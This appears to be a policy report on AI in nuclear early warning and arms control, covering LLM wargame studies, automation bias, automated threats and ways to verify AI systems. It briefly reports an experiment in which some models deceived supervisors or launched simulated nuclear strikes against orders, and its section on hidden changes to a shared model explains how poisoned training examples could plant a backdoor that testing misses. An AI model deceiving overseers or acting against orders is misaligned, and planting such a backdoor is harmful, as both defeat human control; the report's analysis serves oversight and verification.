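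All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation arose because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a fairly high "temperature" setting, which makes a model's output more random. A government could use a lower temperature. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily more cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

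The models' answers depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. On average, they chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, and in 10 percent when advising the United States in the same situations. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Some differences between countries may be appropriate, since their nuclear doctrines differ. But if two rival governments shared a model, they could describe the same crisis, receive different advice, and each suspect that the model was biased towards the other.

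Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a country should cooperate with arms control agreements. GLM, a Chinese model, and Gemini declined about 70 percent of the time. This may overstate their opposition, because they could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers let models reject both options in a small sample of questions, 14 of 24 answers rejected both, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The researchers did not put the questions to human experts, so the benchmark cannot show whether officials would be more or less cautious than the models.

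All of those questions were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that language can matter a great deal. Nine models advised an invented country on the last move of a game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions told the model to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often some of the models launched when their side was already winning and did not need to.

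| Model | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% |

A poor translation might have explained the difference, so Touchent also gave Claude Sonnet the English text and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

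The game is too artificial to predict advice in a real crisis between nuclear powers, because the opponent could not strike back. But it shows that testing a model in one language is not enough. Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, the languages that two of the most likely parties to a treaty would use.

### Can instructions or training make a model more cautious?

A short instruction may considerably reduce escalation by AI models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's simulation with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling the model to write down some ideas for de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations,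 but with the de-escalation instruction it took none.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment gives little support for this, since it tested one small model, with ten runs of each version, and only in a scenario that began peacefully. They also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their aims. A model that gave in to every demand would score well on de-escalation, but no government would want its advice. Anyone who can add a cautious instruction can also delete it or write an aggressive one.

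Training is harder to undo. For most chatbots, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The one model in Rivera's simulation without this training escalated most, according to Elbaum and Panter. Payne suspects that the training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint, but if so, a deadline was enough to overcome much of its effect. Even under the deadline, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war.

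*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this. The paper concludes that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces used such models. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can launch weapons against orders only if somebody has connected it to the weapons, and an air gap would prevent that connection.

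Companies have since released newer versions of most of the models in these experiments, and a military would probably add its own instructions, data and training, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The methods will stay useful for longer, and a government could use them to test its own system by repeating questions, changing the country and language, and imposing deadlines.

### When people rely on a machine's advice

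Governments usually promise that people will make the final decision on nuclear use, but this protects against bad advice only if those people can recognise it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead an officer to act on a false alert, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. People can also reject a machine's output when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

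Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both cost lives. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air defence system killed three people, partly because crews relied on its automated settings, as Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement.

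Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too sceptical of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to the right balance. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's performance was described.

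In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment cannot prove it, because people who choose a military career may already differ from others. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small amount of course credit.

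Identifying aircraft resembles part of a warning officer's work, so these experiments are more relevant to early warning than the games between language models. But the participants faced no threat of nuclear attack and had no experience of a warning centre. Cadets are also poor substitutes for a president, who makes the final decision and may know no more about AI than an average voter.

More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers would have little reason to keep checking the raw data if a warning system had correctly dismissed thousands of sunlit clouds. Commanders could counter this by planting known errors in regular drills. The drills would need to run on equipment separate from the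 live system, because in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens as if it were real.

### Why a state might want an automated threat

A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer. They compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver without a wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

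Automation also has a defensive use. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone had switched it on, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need an automated system too, because newer weapons leave less time to respond.

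A government that is certain it could retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on warning, and so less reason to act on a false alarm. This is a serious argument against a complete ban. But Dead Hand waited for actual explosions and left the final step to a person. A system that launched as soon as warning sensors detected missiles would turn a false alarm into a nuclear strike.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a system of that more dangerous kind in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. They then read that President Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the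 one under Putin's control.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| Expectation of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

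The members of Parliament put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 percent in both versions, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

In August 2026 they returned to the subject in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), warning that a state such as Russia might be tempted to automate its threats to seize territory. They write that automation made the threats more credible and participants more willing to back down, but only the public found the automated threat more credible. The politicians, who are closer to real decisions, did not, so the temptation is probably weaker than the article implies.

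Nuclear threats would also provoke a backlash. Explicit threats of either kind made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. But higher military spending takes years to produce weapons, while a successful threat brings immediate gains, so a leader in a hurry might accept the backlash. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and suggest international limits on AI in nuclear command as one response.

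Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the threatening government would have to prove this, and its opponent might still suspect a hidden override. Under a ban, each state would have the opposite problem of convincing its rivals that people could still stop a launch. The experiments also tested only how the target of the threat responds, so they cannot show whether a leader would dare to give up control of nuclear weapons, which most leaders have good reason to keep.

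### AI as a mediator or a veto

The forum post on Payne's games also suggests that nuclear treaties between hostile governments might use AI systems from a third party to check or veto human decisions to escalate. The systems could hold back an escalation but not start one. This is an opinion, not tested by experiment, but some of the results above are relevant to it.

A mediator has to be impartial. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which language models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. If a mediating system had the same bias, Moscow would have good grounds to reject it. Developers might be able to correct the bias, but each government would want to test the result for itself, and in its own language. A mediator also needs honest information about what each side wants in order to find a compromise that suits both,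 but in Payne's games the players' actions matched their announced intentions only about 70 percent of the time.

Using AI models to suggest terms looks more feasible than using them to judge who is right. The 14 answers in favour of conditional cooperation indicate that models can seek a compromise when the format allows it. Diplomats could read such proposals and discard the bad ones with little harm.

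Letting a model veto a launch would be much riskier. In Touchent's game, five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so they would have blocked very little as safeguards. A stricter model, like other fail-safes, might block a legitimate order. Few governments would connect outside software to their launch process. A state could more easily have its own software raise an objection and require a second person to review the order, provided the review fitted into the few minutes available.

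## Checking another state's AI without exposing secrets

A government that signs an agreement on AI in nuclear warning will want to know whether its rivals are keeping it. Such verification has worked well for missiles, which are large and slow to move, but it is much harder for software. States could probably confirm narrow facts about an agreed program, such as whether anyone has altered its file, but they could hardly prove that a rival's warning system contains no AI.

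### Why missiles are easier to check

A satellite cannot tell a warning site that uses AI from one that does not, because the warning program runs inside buildings that are already full of computers. Missile silos are easier to detect because construction on that scale is visible from orbit. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that workers dug a hole about 24 metres deep and removed some 1,100 cubic metres of earth to build each US Minuteman silo. In 2021, open-source researchers discovered 320 new silos in China, according to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026).

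Inspectors can take measurements when a visual check is not enough. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that trained experts can independently confirm such measurements, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

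Software is also much quicker to change than missiles. Loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and requires heavy vehicles, so a satellite that passes often enough will detect it. An operator could replace an AI model within minutes of the inspectors' departure and keep the approved copy to show them next time.

Inspecting a warning model could also do more harm than inspecting a missile. A rival who could try out the model on test images would learn which launches it misses, and so how to attack without triggering a warning. Counting the warheads on a missile does not teach an inspector how to stop it.

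### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse arms control because inspections that reveal cheating would also reveal information the other side could exploit. It finds the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement therefore has to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

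Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, secret arming does not pay if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

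In an invented example, λ is 10 percent, S is 10 and k is 1. The watching state then needs at least a one in three chance of detection if G is 50, and at least two in three if G is 80. If any inspections giving more than an even chance of detection would expose too many secrets, the states can make a deal when G is 50 but not when G is 80, even though both states would gain from the second deal.

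Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

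These cases show that leaders took the danger of spying seriously. It is less clear that this danger was the decisive obstacle each time, since a government that does not want a deal can use spying as an excuse. Daley (2026) makes a related point about AI in *Proving the Negative*, that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

### What the trade-off means for warning systems

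Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between inspection and secrecy to be worst where a state keeps other secrets next to the thing it has agreed to limit. Few places hold more such secrets than a missile warning centre, where an inspector might learn what the satellites miss, where commanders sit and how long they take to decide. States will therefore tolerate very little inspection there. How much inspection they need depends on what a state could gain by cheating.

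A state would gain little by cheating on most fail-safe measures, because neglecting its own safeguards mainly increases the risk of a disaster that would destroy it too. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest one exception, since a government might automate its launches to make a threat more believable. But the threat would work only if the government told its rivals about the system, which would reveal the cheating.

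A monitoring model shared by rivals would be the hardest system to check. If one side could secretly make the model ignore its missiles, it might be able to launch a surprise attack, so the other would demand very thorough checks, which neither side can accept on this kind of system. Translation software for a hotline would be much easier to check, because it handles messages that the other side will read anyway.

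Better technology does not necessarily ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Jane Vaynman, 2021) argues that tools that see more from outside a country make agreements easier, because nobody has to grant access. Tools that need access help only if the inspected state can control what they collect and confirm that they collect nothing else. But proving this may require the inspecting state to reveal how its tools work. AI is a difficult case because software that can find a violation in a mass of data can also find other secrets.

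Daley describes how checking compliance can become a vicious circle. A state that fears what AI could infer from its data shares less, so its rival grows more doubtful about compliance and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. States also have to consider what future AI might extract from records they share today. Daley is writing about large training runs, but a few years of time-stamped warning reports could likewise show a rival how quickly each sensor responds.

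Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, although weaker early ones repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. He thinks that, with enough preparation, states could check how others train AI on thousands of specialised chips. Such checks would be of little use for early warning, because a program that recognises missile plumes probably needs far less computing power than the models Baker has in mind. A state could therefore train one outside any monitored data centre.

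### Proving that AI is absent

Arms control has ways to check that something is absent. Morić and Korda propose that inspectors visit sites where a state says it keeps no nuclear warheads, and that satellites then monitor those sites for new construction or large deliveries. This is feasible because warheads need bunkers, layers of fencing and sheltered loading areas. But to confirm that a warning network contained no AI, inspectors would have to examine every program on every computer, and the result would be valid only for that day.

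A complete ban might also put several states in breach from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a Washington roundtable said AI is already part of some nuclear command systems. Those governments would have to remove it and then find a way to prove that they had.

It would be easier to show that AI is absent from one place. Inspectors could look for cables or radio links between the warning computers and the launch equipment, or confirm that a launch requires two people to turn switches by hand. Hardware is harder to swap than a file, but inspectors would still need to enter some of a state's most secret rooms, and they could miss a connection hidden elsewhere.

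### Joint tests and software fingerprints

If states permit AI instead of banning it, they can check whether a particular program works as agreed. The simplest method is a joint test set, to which each side would contribute recordings of objects such as research rockets, falling debris and sunlit clouds. Each side would withhold some recordings until the day of the test so that developers could not tune their software to them. Each would then run its program while the other watched.

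A good score would prove only that one version of the program handled those recordings well. Officers could use a different version the next day, and the program might not recognise something new. The experts at the Washington roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning they do very well at some tasks and unexpectedly badly at others. They recommended testing people and software together under realistic conditions, and checking for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and declining accuracy.

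The choice of recordings could ease the secrecy problem. A state's rivals mostly need to know that its software will not mistake something harmless for an attack. A test that used only recordings of harmless objects would check this without revealing how many real missiles the software would miss, which is the more dangerous secret. A program that never raised an alarm would pass, but no government would want to rely on one.

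Cryptographic fingerprints could show whether a program has changed since the test. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file, and altering even one character of the file produces a completely different number. The procedure would have four steps:

1. Both sides examine and test the program.
2. They calculate its fingerprint and each keep a copy.
3. At a later inspection, the operators calculate the fingerprint of the program on the live system.
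4. The inspectors compare the two numbers.

A matching fingerprint would prove that the approved file is still on that computer, while revealing almost nothing about its contents. It would not prove that the computer uses the file. An operator could run a different program and calculate the fingerprint from an approved copy stored on the same machine. To rule this out, inspectors would need hardware they trusted inside the warning centre, and the host would suspect that it was being used to spy.

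### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) designed one for a type of neural network widely used to analyse images. The network's owner can prove that a particular network produced a given answer, or reached a certain accuracy on a public dataset, while keeping its inner workings secret.

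The owner of a warning program would first publish a "commitment", a number that ties the owner to one model without revealing it. The owner would then run the model on the agreed recordings and produce a mathematical proof that the committed model gave the reported answers. The rival could check the proof on its own computers without entering the warning centre.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea to training. Its method, Kaizen, lets a developer prove that it trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. A state could use this to show that nobody had tampered with the training.

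These proofs cover only calculations. A proof of correct training would still be valid if the training data contained deliberate errors, and a proof about one model doesn't show that the officers on duty are using that model. The accuracy figure can itself be a secret. If a rival could choose the test images, it could map the program's weaknesses from its scores without seeing the code. Daley therefore wants designers to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers with other data.

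### A Chinese network for recognising warheads

The most developed example of a jointly built model comes from another part of arms control, warhead verification. An inspector must confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it is designed. One established method compares the object's radiation with a "template" from a genuine warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that a template can leak secrets and works only for warheads of the same design, and they propose replacing it with a neural network.

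Lyu and his colleagues work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which also does research on nuclear weapons. Their system builds on a method that Chinese and American scientists proposed together more than a decade ago. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, a reprinted South China Morning Post report, describes how it would work:

1. Researchers simulate millions of nuclear components. Some contain weapons-grade uranium, while others contain lead or uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb.
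2. They train the network to tell these apart by their neutron patterns.
3. The inspecting and inspected states write, train and check the software together, then seal it.
4. At the inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes stands between the warhead and the detector. It scrambles the neutron signals, hiding the warhead's shape but letting enough radiation through for the network to judge.
5. The two sides repeat the check several times with random variations.

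In simulated tests, the network accepted warheads of several designs, but also other components that contained a similar amount of similarly enriched material, enough for a chain reaction. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success, because a network that cannot tell a warhead from such a component is unlikely to reveal the warhead's design. But it also means the system cannot confirm that an object is a warhead. A state that had promised to dismantle one could hand over a plain lump of weapons-grade uranium and keep the weapon, though it would have to give up real bomb material to do so.

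The Star reports that the network was very accurate, but the tests were simulations. The researchers kept the warhead data secret, which makes their results hard for foreign scientists to check. According to The Star, they had completed only the first of three steps, training and testing the network. They still had to convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to accept it.

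### Hidden changes to a shared model

Lyu and colleagues criticise the information barrier, an older type of device that takes secret measurements and displays only "yes" or "no". They argue that its complicated electronics could contain a back door, a hidden way to extract information or control the result. The same objection applies to their own system because neural networks are opaque. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* notes that sceptics remain wary of this risk.

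Sealing the software would protect it only from later changes. A state could tamper with it before it was sealed, for example by adding a few thousand simulated dummies with an unusual shape to the millions of training examples and labelling them as real warheads. The network might learn to accept dummies of that shape as warheads while classifying everything else correctly. Both sides could inspect the training examples, but they would have to notice the odd ones.

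Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a trick. If one random input in a billion contains the secret pattern, a million random tests would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. Repeating the inspection would not help either, because a fake that matches a hidden pattern in the network would pass every time. Repetition works better against crude fakes. One with an even chance of passing each round would have a one in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent rounds in a row.

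To make tampering harder, each state could generate half the training examples, and a random draw could decide which ones to use. Each could then train the network separately from the same data and starting values, on equipment set up to give identical results, and compare fingerprints of the trained networks. If the fingerprints matched, neither side had interfered with the training. Only careful inspection of the data could show whether either side had supplied misleading examples.

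Warheads suit a sealed network because they stay still, their physics is well understood, and an inspector with doubts can return with another instrument. Missile warning has none of these advantages. New missiles and sensors would require updates, and each update would break the seal. An officer with doubts would have only minutes to resolve them. The two states could avoid the danger by each running their own software, but then they would hardly need a shared model.

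### Inspecting procedures instead of code

Checking human control means watching people at work, because inspecting code cannot show whether a person really makes the decision. An officer may have the power to reject a program's assessment but never use it.

States could begin by exchanging written procedures, such as a rule that officers must look at the raw sensor data before accepting the software's assessment. Each would then invite the other's officers to watch a drill in a training room away from the live system. The visitors could supply some of the false alarms, so that the hosts could not rehearse the answers, and then count how many the staff caught.

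A drill would prove that the staff knew the rules and could apply them under observation, but not that they would follow the rules in a crisis, when commanders may relax them, as the American instruction of 2011 allowed. A host could also put its best team on duty for the visitors.

Drills would reveal less about sensors than software tests would, though a rival could learn how long each step takes and which people the rival would have to delay. The host could limit this by showing the order of the steps but not their real timing. Drills come closer than the other methods to testing most governments' promise that people will decide.

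### Satellites and AI in place of inspectors

AI may be more useful for checking missiles than as a subject of inspection itself. Shortly before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed an interim agreement in a report for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Russia no longer accepted on-site inspections, so the agreement would rely on satellites. Under what they call "cooperative technical means", states would show their forces to each other's satellites. They might open a silo door at a time the other side chose, or uncover the front of a missile so that analysts could count its warheads.

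AI would help most with bombers. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness, would monitor the air bases, and software would find, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read codes painted on the bombers. Software could also compare radar images taken days apart to detect disturbed ground around warhead stores. The host could make lorry tracks easier to see by covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them.

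Satellite images limit what any software can conclude. Good commercial pictures show details about 30 centimetres across. In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether it showed missile canisters or protective seals. The fins that mark a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber would fill a single pixel. Some American government satellites take pictures about three times as sharp, but no satellite picture can show whether a warhead is real or a decoy. A state could also move weapons between passes, because satellite orbits are predictable.

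Training data are another weakness. Sara Al-Sayed studies how bias in these data could distort the way AI interprets images of strategic weapons (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Sara Al-Sayed*). As with nuclear attacks, developers have few real examples of secret warhead transfers, so a model may be least reliable on the violations that matter most. The inspected state could also poison the data with decoys or new paint.

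In an assessment from January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda find some encouragement in this and conclude that remote monitoring can detect large violations. Their conclusion is plausible, but American officials could draw on every kind of secret intelligence, so the assessment does not show that AI analysis of satellite pictures would have been enough.

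For satellite verification, rivals could buy the same commercial images and analyse them with their own software. Neither would have to inspect the other's AI, as they would with a shared warning model. If their counts differed, analysts could spend days comparing the images before anyone made an accusation.

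## What the treaty text would have to settle

Negotiators could start from the closest precedent, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). Its 19 short articles set out rules on staff, funding, software and withdrawal for a warning centre in Moscow that never opened. But the memorandum was designed for a simple display of launch reports. A treaty on AI would also have to settle questions such as who may change a model after both sides have approved it.

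| Question | Main options |
|---|---|
| Which software does the treaty cover? | Certain techniques, certain functions, or a list of named systems |
| What is AI's status? | Required, permitted on conditions, or forbidden |
| Who receives an alert? | One party's officers, both parties' officers, or leaders directly |
| What may happen without a human decision? | Nothing, technical steps only, steps to protect forces, or a block on launch |
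| Who owns and runs the system? | Each party separately, both together, or a neutral body |
| Who is liable for errors? | Nobody, the party that supplied the data, or the developer |
| Who approves updates? | Each party alone, both by agreement, or a technical body subject to veto |
| What continues in wartime? | Everything, nothing, or only messages and launch notices |
| Who must join? | Two rivals, the P5, or all nuclear-armed states |
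| How does a party leave? | Freely after notice, only for stated reasons, or never during a war |

### Which systems count

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty to stop the development of AI that far surpasses people. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, but warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push developers towards other methods. They want to exempt obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition. In early warning, that exemption would leave a large gap, because a program that finds missile plumes in satellite pictures does image recognition.

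A definition based on function would avoid both problems. It could cover any software that identifies missiles, estimates the chance of an attack or summarises a warning for leaders, however the software works. But it would also cover the programs that have sorted objects at American radar sites for decades. A ban using this definition would outlaw systems that states already depend on, but a requirement to test them would do little harm.

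Negotiators could instead list individual systems, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed ships to be scrapped. A list is clear, but each government would have to reveal which systems it runs, and the treaty would not cover any system left off.

The term NC3 also has different meanings in China and the United States. Su and colleagues found that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, making decisions and directing forces. The same treaty sentence could therefore bind the United States more broadly than China. In 2000 negotiators used numbers to define missiles. An intercontinental missile, for example, was a land-based weapon with a range above 5,500 kilometres, according to the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000). No such number exists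 for warning software, but a treaty could define early warning as every step between a sensor and the report that reaches a head of government.

### Require, permit or forbid

*AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023) proposed that the P5 lead negotiations to ban research and development of semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Greene wants to keep such technology out of nuclear command altogether, but a ban on weapons would not clearly apply to software that only reports launches. A ban on research would be very hard to verify because the same techniques have many civilian uses.

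Combining bans with regulation looks more practical. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*, support is growing in talks on autonomous conventional weapons for a two-tier structure that would ban some weapons and regulate others. A nuclear treaty could ban AI from issuing launch orders and set conditions for its use in early warning.

A duty to use AI would be harder to defend, because it might force a government to rely on a program it distrusts, and an error in a program that every state had to use could mislead them all at once. If the aim is fewer false alarms, the treaty could require officers to check each warning against data from a second kind of sensor, and let each state decide whether AI would help.

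Even states that permit AI may disagree about which errors matter most. Su and colleagues note that some states fear missing a fast or stealthy attack, which can lead them to automate more. Suppose one state considers a missed attack ten times as bad as a false alarm. It would want an alert whenever the probability of an attack exceeded 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9 percent. A state that considered the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50 percent. A joint system that output only "attack" or "no attack" would have to use one threshold for both states. If it output a probability, each state could apply its own threshold.

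### Who gets the alert, and what may follow automatically

At the Moscow centre, reports would have gone to duty officers from both countries. An AI system could save a minute or two by alerting leaders directly, but it would bypass the kind of officers who recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Alerting both parties at once would let the accused government respond immediately, but it would also reveal to a real attacker that the other side had detected the attack.

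Promises of human control usually concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US nuclear policy review went further, Greene recounts, by keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" could include early warning, but it is unclear from the phrase which actions are critical. The American think tank CNAS (2025) has called for criteria for exactly how and when people should stay in the loop.

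It would be clearer to list what the software may and may not do. It might be allowed to point another sensor at a suspected launch, request more data and alert duty officers. It would not be allowed to raise the alert level of nuclear forces or prepare a launch order. Officers would also need the authority to switch it off during an alarm. Su and colleagues cite a UN report on autonomous weapons that says operators need to be able to interrupt or deactivate a system.

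Steps to protect forces are harder to classify. In June 1980 an American command plane took off under standing procedures, although officers had already judged the alarm false. A rule requiring a human decision before launch would not have prevented that takeoff. People following a fixed checklist can act almost as automatically as software, so the treaty would have to cover the checklist too.

### When the joint system contradicts a party's own sensors

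American satellites might report missiles rising from Russia while a joint system that uses both countries' data reports no launch. The satellites may have registered sunlight as missile plumes. The joint system's model may have failed to recognise a new type of missile, or Russia may have tampered with the model or its data. American officers would have only minutes to work out which explanation was correct.

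If the joint system had analysed the same satellite images, officers could look at the raw pictures to see which program was more likely to be wrong. They would also have to judge how much the joint report was worth. Suppose that, on the satellite evidence alone, they put the chance of an attack at 50 percent. The joint system reports "no launch" in 95 percent of false alarms, but also in 5 percent of real attacks. Its report would then reduce the chance of an attack to 5 percent:

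(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

If the officers thought an attacker had an even chance of fooling the system, the same report would reduce the figure only to about 34 percent. Their next step would depend on the treaty.

| Rule | What the parties would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The joint report is advisory | American officers give the president both results, and the president decides | The president may trust the wrong one |
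| The parties must consult | American officers ask Russia for an explanation, and Russia has to reply within minutes | Russia would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one |
| The party must wait for radar | The president delays any launch until radar can confirm or contradict the satellites | A submarine-launched missile may leave no time to wait |
| The joint system blocks a launch | American launch equipment rejects orders until the joint system reports an attack | An error or sabotage could prevent retaliation |

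The first two rules could both apply, because a call to Moscow need not delay the president's decision. Negotiators in 2000 foresaw such "ambiguous situations" but left the procedures for later.

A rule to wait for radar detection before launching would offer more protection. On Blair's timetable, it would leave the president two to seven minutes to decide after radar detected the missiles. The rule would need an exception for radars that were broken or under attack, and a president who wanted to launch could misuse that exception. A government could still adopt the rule for itself without giving a rival any control over its weapons.

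An automatic block would prevent a mistaken launch if the satellites gave a false alarm. But deterrence depends on a rival believing that an attack would bring retaliation. A rival that could make the joint system report "no launch" might keep American missiles in their silos until its own warheads destroyed them. The United States would therefore have to trust that nobody, including the rival that helped build the system, could deceive it.

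The text would also have to settle whether the block stays in place when the connection fails. If it did, an attacker could stop retaliation by cutting a cable or destroying the joint centre, and if it lifted, a government determined to launch could cut its own cable. More reliable equipment would not solve this, because in both cases someone would break the link on purpose.

A weaker block could apply only to launch on warning and end once sensors detected a nuclear explosion on the country's territory. A state whose submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate could accept this more easily. But it could also give up launch on warning on its own, without connecting foreign software to its weapons. A state with vulnerable missiles would have the most to lose from the block and is also the most likely to launch on a false alarm.

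### Ownership, money and staff

Under the 2000 memorandum, each country kept ownership of any software it supplied. That rule would not work for a model trained on both countries' data, because nobody could separate the American part from the Russian part. If the project ended, each side would have to let the other keep the model or trust it to delete every copy. Each should therefore contribute only recordings it is willing to let the other keep permanently.

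The two governments were to split the centre's costs equally, but their joint statement made the payments subject to the availability of funds, according to the White House, so either could have withheld money without breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues would fund their proposed organisation through assessed contributions from the states on its governing council, initially the United States and China. That would make the duty to pay clearer, but these two governments could still halt the organisation's work by withholding money.

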